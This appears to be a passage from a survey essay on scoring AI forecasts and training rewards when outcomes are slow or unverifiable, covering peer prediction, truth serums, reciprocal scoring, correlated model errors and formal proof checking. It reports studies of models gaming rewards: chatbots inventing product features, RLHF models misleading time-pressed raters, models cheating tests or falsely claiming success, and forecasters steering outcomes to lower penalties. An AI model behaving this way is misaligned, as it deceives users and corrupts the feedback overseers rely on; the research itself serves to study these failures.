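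Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, examined 150 attempts by AI agents to answer 30 live questions. The agents picked the right outcome about as often when their research or reasoning contained errors as when it didn't. Chai and colleagues concluded that outcomes are a poor guide to whether reasoning is sound, although the result could also mean that many of the errors did little harm.

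Chai and colleagues replaced outcome rewards with a rubric. The agent works in stages and writes a summary after each one. A judge model, which isn't shown the outcome, marks each stage on its searches, its use of evidence, its reasoning, its probabilities and the accuracy of its summary. A stage with a serious fault, such as an invented fact, gets a reward of −1 whatever its other merits. Chai and colleagues prove that if the judge's marks correctly reflect the expected final score, these rewards push training in the same direction on average as outcome rewards would, with less noise.

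They tested the method on a model with 35 billion parameters, using 126 questions from the prediction market Polymarket.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.221 |
| Same model, working in stages | 0.193 |
| After training on examples of working in stages | 0.162 |
| After further training with the rubric | 0.147 |
| Market price | 0.134 |

The rubric contributed the smallest of the three improvements here. It made a larger difference on ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, where training with it lowered the score from 0.192 to 0.151. The main results include no version trained on outcomes, so they don't show whether the rubric or outcomes work better as a reward. The judge's marks are proxy labels, like any judge's. But in forecasting the outcomes eventually become known, so researchers can at least check whether agents trained on the marks make better forecasts.

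### How accurate AI forecasters are

The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people at forecasting questions that resolve within a few months. Metaculus's FutureEval tournament compares AI forecasting bots with professional forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. That gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

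ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms, which no AI system had done before. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it compares them with newer systems using a statistical extrapolation that it acknowledges becomes less reliable over time.

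Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, disputes the significance of this result in *Not So Fast*. It points out that sports databases or climate records are enough to answer some of the questions, and asks whether the top systems are mostly reusing market prices. The second objection applies less to FutureEval, because in its spring tournament, which also ended close to a draw, Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that bots couldn't copy them.

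Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argued in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). In his view, using the forecasts may be the harder problem, because decision-makers also need to know what would make an outcome more or less likely.

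### Ten and twenty-five years ahead

There is much less evidence about long-range forecasts. Many old predictions are hard to score, and Open Philanthropy notes that vague wording can make it impossible to judge whether a forecast was right.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored some forecasts that were precise enough to check. In 1988 and 1997, small groups of forecasters estimated the chance that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that particular borders would change.

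On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for other forecasters. The specialists also beat a formula that used the true frequency of such events, which nobody could have known at the time. On borders, specialists did no better than the others (0.097 compared with 0.092), and errors grew about 2.5 times as fast with the length of the forecast.

People can sometimes forecast usefully 25 years ahead, but these questions favored them because Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly. Over 25 years, the answer was "no change" for 88% of the nuclear questions and 77% of the border questions. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up article, suggests that most of the questions were easy, that the forecasters were unusually gifted, or, most likely, a mix of the two. A user's satisfaction with a job can change much faster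 than a border, so these results are little evidence of how well people can forecast it even two years ahead.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. Specialists in nuclear proliferation put it at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. They would have scored worse if someone had, but neither outcome would have shown which estimate was more reasonable, because one decade provides only one observation.

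Tetlock and colleagues recommend the log score for such risks because it heavily penalises anyone who dismissed a catastrophe that then happens. But the penalty comes only after the catastrophe. Until then, a forecaster that gives an AI disaster a probability of zero has a perfect score under either rule.

### Rating advice after seeing what it led to

Ordinary raters make forecasts too, although nobody asks them for a probability. Someone who rates career advice at the end of a chat has to guess how the advice will turn out, and the advice itself influences that guess. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose showing raters a simulated outcome before they give a rating.

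In the main experiment, a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products. The chatbot can see a table of the products' features, but the customer has to ask about them. Under standard RLHF, the rater judges the conversation as soon as it ends. Under RLHS, the rater judges it only after the customer has decided what to buy and another model has simulated the result. For example, the customer may find that a television lacks the 8K resolution they needed. During training, language models played both the customers and the raters.

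Liang and colleagues also calculated each customer's utility, a measure of how well the customer really did. Buying a product without the required feature counts as −1 and buying nothing counts as 0. Buying a suitable product counts as the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the maximum is 1. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked. With simulated outcomes, satisfaction and utility rose together.

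They then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

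The two chatbots received almost the same ratings straight after the chat, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one.

The method depends on the simulator, but Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator gives the chatbot no reason to lie, provided that the conversation doesn't affect the simulator's model of the world. For example, a chatbot may persuade a rater that a television has 8K resolution, but that claim can't change the television's resolution in a simulator that doesn't receive the chat as input.

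The chatbot could still gain by steering customers towards whatever the simulator overrates. This hardly matters in the shop, because the table of features shows whether a television has 8K resolution. To judge career advice, the simulator would have to predict what working for the new employer will be like, which is the original forecasting problem. If the simulator were too optimistic about small companies, the assistant would learn to recommend them, and raters would approve because they would see only the simulated success. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages.

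### Forecasts about actions nobody takes

The forecaster assigned 55% and 62% to the two replies for the user with the job offer, but the user could receive only one of them. The forecast for the other reply will never resolve because it concerns an unobserved potential outcome.

Some of the forecaster's errors are much more persistent than others. If it overrates a kind of advice, the assistant gives that advice, and the developer can correct the forecaster when the outcomes are worse than predicted. But the assistant stops giving advice that the forecaster underrates, so no outcome ever reveals the mistake.

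Decision markets have the same problem. In a decision market, people bet on what would happen under each of several options, and an organisation chooses the option with the most favorable price. It then cancels the bets on the other options and returns the money, so nobody loses money for being wrong about them.

Scoring only the chosen option can even reward dishonesty under a proper scoring rule. Suppose the forecaster believes that reply A has a 50% chance of success and reply B has a 10% chance. The developer uses whichever reply gets the higher forecast and applies the Brier penalty to that forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the developer uses A and the expected penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives A only 5%, the developer uses B and the expected penalty is 0.09. The forecaster lowers its expected penalty by steering the developer towards the reply that is more likely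 to fail, because that reply's outcome is easier to predict.

The remedy is to choose partly at random. The developer can still favor the reply with the higher forecast, but gives each reply a known chance of being used, $\pi_A$ or $\pi_B$, and divides the penalty by that chance. If the expected penalties for the two forecasts are $S_A$ and $S_B$, the overall expected penalty is

$$\pi_A\frac{S_A}{\pi_A}+\pi_B\frac{S_B}{\pi_B}=S_A+S_B$$

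The chances cancel, so the forecaster can't gain by influencing the choice. Its best strategy is to be honest about both replies.

Randomising also prevents confusion between what an action causes and what it reveals. Traders might correctly predict that people who resign will be happier than people who stay, because people tend to resign when they have a good offer. That prediction wouldn't show that advising someone to resign will make them happier. If chance decides who gets the advice, people with good offers are no more likely to get it than anyone else.

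The drawback is that the developer must sometimes use a reply that looks worse. It can do this rarely, but if a reply has a 1% chance of being used, the developer has to multiply its penalty by 100 when it is used, which makes the scores very noisy. If a reply could cause a catastrophe, even a 1% chance of using it is far too high.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Turtel and colleagues trained their model on events it could not influence, but a career forecast could affect its own outcome. Users who hear that they will probably leave a new job within two years may put less effort into it.

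Suppose the chance that a user leaves is 20% plus 0.6 times the forecast they hear. A forecast of 50% is then accurate, because 20% + 30% = 50%, and its expected Brier penalty is 0.25. A forecast of 100% raises the chance of leaving to 80%, so it is wrong by 20 points, but its expected penalty is only 0.20 because the outcome has become more predictable. A forecast of 0% lowers the chance to 20% and has the same expected penalty. Training on the Brier score would therefore favor the two extreme forecasts over the accurate one.

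The developer can block this route by hiding the forecasts from users. Forecasts used as rewards can still affect users indirectly, by changing the assistant's advice. A stricter precaution is to withhold a random sample of forecasts from everyone, including the assistant's training process, and score the forecaster only on those, so that no scored forecast can have affected its own outcome. But the forecaster then learns what happens when nobody acts on its forecasts, which may differ from what happens when people do. Xu and colleagues list feedback between forecasts and outcomes among the problems that future research needs to solve.

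### Training against the forecaster's errors

Even an honest forecaster with no influence on events will make mistakes, and an assistant trained to get higher forecasts will tend to find replies that the forecaster overrates. Suppose every possible reply has a 60% chance of satisfying the user, and the forecaster's estimates have random errors, typically of 5 points. The highest forecast will average about 68% among ten replies and about 76% among a thousand, although the real chance is still 60%. If the replies also differ in quality, some of the apparent gain is real, but the highest forecasts still tend to be too high.

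Systematic errors are worse, because the assistant can learn to cause them reliably, as Liang and colleagues' chatbot did with its raters. A good record on Metaculus questions doesn't rule this out, since nobody designed those questions to mislead the forecaster. A forecaster may be accurate on ordinary advice and fail on the unusual replies that heavy training produces. Using several forecasters would help if they made different mistakes, but models trained on similar data may make the same ones.

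The developer can correct the forecaster once outcomes for the new replies arrive, but if an outcome takes two years, the assistant may have exploited the error for that long. It would help if the forecaster also predicted things that resolve sooner, such as whether the user will check the contract before signing it. If the forecaster becomes too optimistic about these as the assistant's training continues, the developer has reason to stop and investigate.

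## Scoring answers that will never be checked

A developer can't wait for an outcome to score some forecasts, such as those about choices nobody made or about human extinction. But the developer can put such a question to several people and score each person's report against the others. The developer hopes that people who examine the same thing and honestly report what they find will agree more than people who guess or lie.

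The simplest method rewards exact agreement. In 2004 Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish turned it into a computer game in which two players see the same picture and score when their descriptions match. The game produces labels cheaply, but it favors obvious ones. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) gives the example of a player who recognizes an Iberian lynx but should just type "lynx", because the partner probably doesn't know the species.

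### Peer prediction

Rewarding agreement can also encourage lies. Suppose raters judge whether the careers assistant's replies are sound, and half of the replies are good. Raters approve 90% of the good replies and, as in an earlier example, 60% of the bad ones. A reply in which a rater spots a problem is then 80% likely to be bad. But the chance that another rater will approve it is still 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 90% = 66%. If the developer pays for matching verdicts, the rater who spotted the problem can expect to earn more by approving the reply.

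In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a remedy called peer prediction. The developer treats each rater's verdict as a forecast of another rater's verdict. "Unsound" counts as a forecast that the other rater has a 66% chance of approving the reply, and "sound" as a forecast of 78%, which is what a rater who likes the reply should expect. The developer then uses a proper scoring rule to score the forecast against the other rater's verdict. For the rater who spotted the problem, the expected Brier penalty is 0.224 for honesty and 0.239 for lying, so honesty is the better choice if the other rater is honest too.

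To calculate the 66% and 78%, the developer has to know how often raters approve bad replies, and can't learn this from approvals alone. Raters could also get lower penalties without reading the replies. If they all approve everything, each gets a penalty of 0.048, compared with an average of 0.185 if they are all honest.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) replaces the developer's knowledge with the raters' own expectations. Each rater gives a verdict and also predicts what share of the group will give each verdict. A verdict scores well if it is surprisingly common, meaning that more people give it than the group predicted:

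$$\text{score}=\ln\frac{\text{actual share}}{\text{predicted share}}$$

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. A separate score rewards raters for predicting the actual shares accurately.

Suppose a large group judges one of the bad replies. As before, 60% approve it. Those who approve it predict that 78% of the group will approve, and the rest predict 66%.

| | "Sound" | "Unsound" |
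|---|---|---|
| Actual share of verdicts | 60% | 40% |
| Predicted share | 73% | 26% |
| Score | −0.20 | +0.42 |

"Sound" would win a vote, but "unsound" gets the higher score, and in this case it is also correct.

Honest verdicts have higher expected scores because people's own verdicts affect what they expect of others. Raters who spot the problem expect 34% of the group to object, while those who miss it expect 22%. A rater who spots the problem should therefore think that the group will underestimate how many people object. That rater's expected score is 0.17 for an honest verdict and −0.12 for approval. If everyone approves everything and predicts that everyone will, the actual and predicted shares are equal, so every verdict scores zero and lazy agreement is no longer rewarded.

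The method needs a large group whose members start with the same beliefs about how often people approve good and bad replies. If those beliefs are badly wrong, the surprisingly common verdict may be wrong. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for unverifiable questions and found only limited and generally weak evidence that they make people more truthful. Most of these mechanisms are very hard to explain, and people can't respond to an incentive they don't understand.

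### Self-resolving prediction markets

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that also combines everyone's information into one forecast. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds any private information and states a probability. After each forecast the market closes with a fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The last forecast stands in for the missing outcome because the last forecaster has seen all the others.

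Most forecasters earn money by moving the forecast towards the final one. If someone changes the forecast from $p$ to $q$ and the final forecast is $r$, the payment is

$$r\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

For example, someone who moves the forecast from 50% to 60% gains 0.10 if the final forecast is 80% and loses 0.10 if it is 30%.

The last few forecasters get a flat fee instead. Someone near the end might otherwise state a false probability to mislead the final forecaster, whose answer would determine the payment. Earlier forecasters have less to gain from this, because many others will add information after them.

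Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, so no forecaster gains by lying if all the others are honest. They assume that forecasters are fully rational and share a common prior, which means that before receiving any private information, they all assign the same probability to every combination of outcome and evidence. They also assume that the forecasters' evidence is conditionally independent, so if you already knew the truth, one forecaster's evidence wouldn't help you predict another's.

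Twenty advisers might roughly meet this condition if each had interviewed a different employee of the new company, but they would not if they had all read the same misleading press release. In that second case, if the final forecaster mistook their reports for twenty separate pieces of evidence, the market would pay people for moving towards the press release's error.

### Two studies of reciprocal scoring

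Reciprocal scoring is much easier to explain. Organizers divide forecasters with good records into two teams and reward each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reciprocal Scoring* that the best way to predict what a careful team will conclude is to research the question carefully. They acknowledge that forecasters could also win without doing any research. If asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, everyone could answer zero and share the prize. In their model, this strategy fails if forecasters know that at least one of them will always do the research, and expect careful research to lead everyone to the same answer.

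Their first study tested the method on questions that would resolve within a month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on the true outcomes, and another for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of 17 superforecasters. The control group was entered in a prize lottery, regardless of accuracy.

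| Group | People | Median error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 |
| Scored on true outcomes | 423 | −0.53 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 |

The errors are in standard deviations, with the control group's mean set to zero. Reciprocal scoring did about as well as scoring on outcomes (p = 0.40), but it did slightly worse on a second measure that used each person's full range of estimates (p = 0.03).

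Lehmann points out that this design departs from the core idea of two groups predicting each other. The participants predicted a separate panel of experts, whom Karger and colleagues scored against the true outcomes. The study therefore shows that people will try to be accurate when they have to match accurate experts, but not that two teams can keep each other accurate when neither will ever see an outcome.

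The second study did use two teams, each with a dozen highly accurate forecasters. In August 2020 they estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 with no sudden change of policy, and how many would die under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. Over two weeks, without communicating with each other, the teams ranked the policies similarly by how many lives they would save in 2020 (a rank correlation of 0.83). Both teams also had an incentive to guess what the other would think. Of 19 participants who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though they put the average difference at 15%.

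Nobody can check most of these estimates, but the forecasts without a policy change can be compared with later deaths. The combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and just under 379,000 people died. The forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people had died by late September. The policy rankings agreed with later research in some cases, such as the small benefit of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. But the forecasters ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, while several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order in their question was stricter than most of those studied.

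### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommended reciprocal scoring for catastrophes, where feedback on accuracy is slow. The Forecasting Research Institute used it that year in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. For questions about years after 2030, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the experts and superforecasters would forecast. Their reciprocal scores depended on those predictions.

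The median forecast that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Participants discussed their forecasts for four months and had incentives to share their best arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group persuaded the other much. The scoring gave them little reason to converge. Someone who expected the superforecasters to choose 0.4% and the experts 3% could score well by predicting those figures while personally believing the risk was 20%.

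Participants with better reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of the risk. Perhaps those estimates were more accurate, but people who hold a common view may find it easier to guess what others think. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who had often discussed forecasts together. They were no better than the experts at predicting the experts.

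The first resolved questions don't settle the matter either. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI made on four benchmarks, while experts gave 24.6%. But across all 38 resolved questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy barely correlated with their views on long-run risk.

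### Errors that everyone shares

Even a perfect reciprocal score is compatible with a large error. Suppose the true answer is $\theta$, both teams share an error $b$, and each team also has an error of its own, $e_1$ or $e_2$. The difference between their forecasts is

$$(\theta+b+e_1)-(\theta+b+e_2)=e_1-e_2$$

The shared error $b$ cancels, so it doesn't affect the score. Larger teams shrink $e_1$ and $e_2$ and improve the scores, but $b$ stays the same. The Bayesian truth serum can favor a minority who notice a problem, but not if nobody notices it. If raters approved bad replies exactly as often as good ones, no comparison of their reports could distinguish the two.

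This is a bigger problem for AI models, because many learn from similar data by similar methods. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. If forecasters are equally accurate and their errors correlate at 0.2, averaging three forecasts reduces the typical error by 32%, and averaging a thousand reduces it by 55%. At a correlation of 0.77, the reductions are only 8% and 12%.

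Comparing answers from different companies' models doesn't necessarily reveal errors, because the models can make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two models with no publicly stated connection that gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to have more similar errors, so the problem may grow as models improve. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered legal questions incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

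Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tried several ways of polling models on five benchmarks. Polling brought no consistent gain in accuracy, even with 25 times the compute of a single answer. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that models in a simulated group discussion agreed almost completely on a disguised version of a well-known logic puzzle, but were mostly wrong.

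Agreement between models can still be useful when their errors are different enough. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that a vote among independently trained models can select correct answers to reasoning problems better than a model trained to score the individual steps. According to its analysis, the deciding factor is whether the models' errors are independent. Developers can measure that independence on problems with known answers, but they have to assume it also holds for problems without them.

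### Training models on each other's answers

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction instead of a simple vote. Two models answer a question separately. A third model, called the expert, estimates the probability of the second answer before and after reading the first. The first model's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. The idea is that a well-informed answer helps to predict even mistaken ones, much as a student who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where classmates will go wrong.

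Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer scores. Retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Rating answers directly with a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well. To check the result, the researchers used questions with known answers but hid those answers from the training process.

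The method did worse when honest models were not in the majority. With four models and one choice of expert, deceptive answers scored higher once two of the models were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers sometimes still scored higher. The correlation between peer scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics, where answers are often easy to check anyway, to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. There is therefore little reason to expect the method to work as well for career advice as it did for mathematics.

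In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) tested an extreme case of similar reporters, in which the whole group was 64 answers from the same model. The model answered true-or-false questions that came with a user's opinion, and with each answer it predicted what percentage of people would answer "true". They rewarded it with a Bayesian truth serum score. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user's opinion was added fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%.

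Rewarding surprisingly common answers may not have caused the improvement. Rewarding only the predictions worked nearly as well, for reasons Mytsyk and colleagues can't explain. When they rewarded only surprisingly common answers, the model ended up giving the same answer to every question. It looked free of sycophancy because its answers never changed. They noticed the failure because they had an answer key, which showed that its accuracy was about 50%.

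Their method also judges honesty by the model's own beliefs, and they warn that it would preserve any mistakes in those beliefs. A careers assistant trained this way might stop flattering users who have already decided to resign, but it would still be too optimistic about small companies if the underlying model was.

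## Correctness on tasks that people cannot check

If someone can check answers directly, developers do not need to compare them with one another, and checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Someone looking for the prime factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in order will find 83 on the 23rd attempt, but they need only one multiplication to check that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

RLHF relies on evaluation being easier than production. A person who can't write a good cover letter can often tell which of two letters is better. Leike (2024) claimed in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this also holds for alignment research. If so, people could train an AI to do better alignment research than any example they could give it to copy.

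Some answers are easier to produce than to check. Suppose the careers assistant receives an 80-page employment contract and replies that it contains nothing unusual. The reply is easy to write, but checking it requires reading the whole contract. If one page contains a harmful clause and the user has time to read only eight pages, chosen at random, they have a 10% chance of finding it.

Apart from the difficulty of length, raters may lack context, for example if they see the assistant's summary but not the contract. They may also not know a concept the answer depends on, such as an obscure legal doctrine that makes the clause unenforceable. If the question is whether the clause matters enough to turn the job down, they need the same judgment to check the answer as to produce it.

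AI assistance can help with some of this checking. Leike described an OpenAI experiment in which people inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers to coding tasks and a critic model learned to find them. The critic missed fewer bugs than ChatGPT did, at least among bugs of the kind it had trained on. When people used the critic to judge programs without running them, their accuracy rose by too little to rule out chance.

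In another experiment, researchers trained a model to write solutions that are easier to check. An "honest prover" tried to convince a small verifier model of correct solutions to school maths problems, while a "sneaky prover" tried to convince it of wrong ones. As training went on, people given 45 seconds per solution became better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, people became worse at this. But the model that wrote checkable solutions solved far fewer problems than it could have.

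### Raters who accept more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when raters have too little time to check a model's work. They used two tasks with known answers, which the raters could not see. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the model's choice was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program, and could run it and write their own tests. Raters were paid more for correct verdicts.

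For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model with a reward model fitted to human judgments of similar arguments, and another with a reward model fitted to general chatbot preferences. For programming, they had noticed that people usually tried only two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

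| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

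RLHF barely changed the models' actual correctness. Raters spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF, so they weren't putting in less effort. When Wen and colleagues trained models on the true labels instead, correctness improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

After RLHF, the reading models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read. In one case, its program passed all the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full test set. The program written by the model before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set, and its error was easy to spot. A probe that had detected planted bad behaviour almost perfectly in another model did little better than chance here.

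Later work casts doubt on the cause of these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reran part of the experiment. They found that the training software cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, by GPT-4o's assessment. The reward models never received the passages. A model trained under these conditions can learn to sound right but not to be right.

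Chandna and colleagues switched to a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. With the general-preference reward, accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not retrain the programming model, but found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. A tight limit on program length may also have encouraged dense code.

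Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, so its results still stand as measurements of those particular models. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. But the original experiment is now weak evidence about ordinary RLHF on questions the model can answer. It is more relevant to questions whose answers neither the model nor the reward model can find, such as those about career advice, where nobody can supply the missing information. Models also misbehave on tasks they can't do properly. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples.

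### Trusting and suspicious raters

More time would have helped Wen and colleagues' raters, who had the passage in front of them, but not the raters in Lang and colleagues' hidden error message example, because the log they read doesn't contain the evidence. Another of Lang and colleagues' examples shows that making raters more suspicious doesn't necessarily help either.

An AI assistant has to install a piece of software called NumPy. With the normal settings, a successful installation leaves nothing in the log, so it looks the same as no installation. The assistant can also log every step, but the rater dislikes reading long logs. Suppose that an installation succeeds half the time and success is worth 10, or 8 with the long log. Failure is worth 0 and always leaves a visible error, and skipping the installation is also worth 0. If a rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a probability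 $t$ that the software is there, the average ratings are:

| What the assistant does | True value | Average rating | If $t$ = 90% | If $t$ = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | $10t$ | 9 | 3 |
| Installs, logging only errors | 5 | $5t$ | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Installs, logging everything | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Installing with the normal settings is the best choice, but it is never the highest rated when $t$ is above zero, because skipping the installation is always rated twice as high. RLHF favors skipping the installation if $t$ is above 40% and the long log if $t$ is below 40%.

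Lang and colleagues call skipping the installation "deceptive inflation" and choosing the long log "overjustification". They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

In the NumPy example, a developer who knows what raters believe when they see an empty log can recover the true values from the raters' comparisons. Across four small simulations of the two examples, standard RLHF never found the best behaviour. A version that modeled the rater's beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. They prove that if the comparisons are enough to recover the true values, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result. They also mention combining many cheap ratings with a few from people who can see everything the assistant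 did. That would work for an installation, but in other tasks the complete record may be too long or too technical for anyone to judge.

### What a proof checker can certify

In formal mathematics, even long and difficult answers can now be checked, because proof assistants such as Lean use a computer to check every step of a proof. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof on the third day of a run, and Lean verified it.

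The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture concerns polynomials that take a string of bits and return a number between 0 and 1. It states that some bit always matters a good deal, however long the string. More exactly, the bit's influence is at least a fixed power of $v/d$, where $v$ is the polynomial's variance and $d$ its degree. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson announced a proof by two human mathematicians, who then retracted it because a colleague found an apparently fatal flaw in one lemma. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) accepted the new proof before understanding it, because it had a Lean certificate and other experts had read and understood it.

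Later that month, Levent Alpöge released an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis with 17 million lines of Lean code. Reading it nonstop at one line a second would take more than six months. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release. Software confirmed that the code compiled, that the proof was valid, and that it proved exactly the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. But the community relied on earlier vetting by experts in Lean and number theory to know that this statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis.

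Proof checkers can have bugs. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that past bugs in Lean allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and warns that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such bugs. Using several independent checkers, as the community did for the Riemann hypothesis, reduces this risk. When Aaronson wrote, several AI results without a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted, but none with one had.

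It is harder to tell whether a formal statement captures the question people care about. Aaronson and Ambainis had shown that their conjecture would rule out exponential quantum speedups for yes-or-no questions about most random inputs. After the proof appeared, one computer scientist told a large audience that it had killed the dream of quantum supremacy, meaning quantum computers that outperform ordinary ones. Aaronson points out that the theorem does not affect the best-known quantum algorithm, which factors large numbers, or simulations of physics and chemistry.

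The same mistake could have worse consequences in alignment. Suppose researchers define an honest assistant as one that never states a falsehood, and a computer-checked proof shows that a design meets this definition. Even if the proof is flawless, the assistant could still mislead users by leaving things out. Two teams could formalise "honest" separately and check whether their definitions are equivalent. This would catch mistakes in the formal language, but not an idea that both teams had overlooked.

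Much of research is never stated formally, so a proof checker can't show whether an experiment on honesty was well designed or whether the researchers should have studied something else. PSI's system did not have to find a problem worth studying, because people had already spent years establishing that the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture was worth proving.

### The dispute over conceptual alignment research

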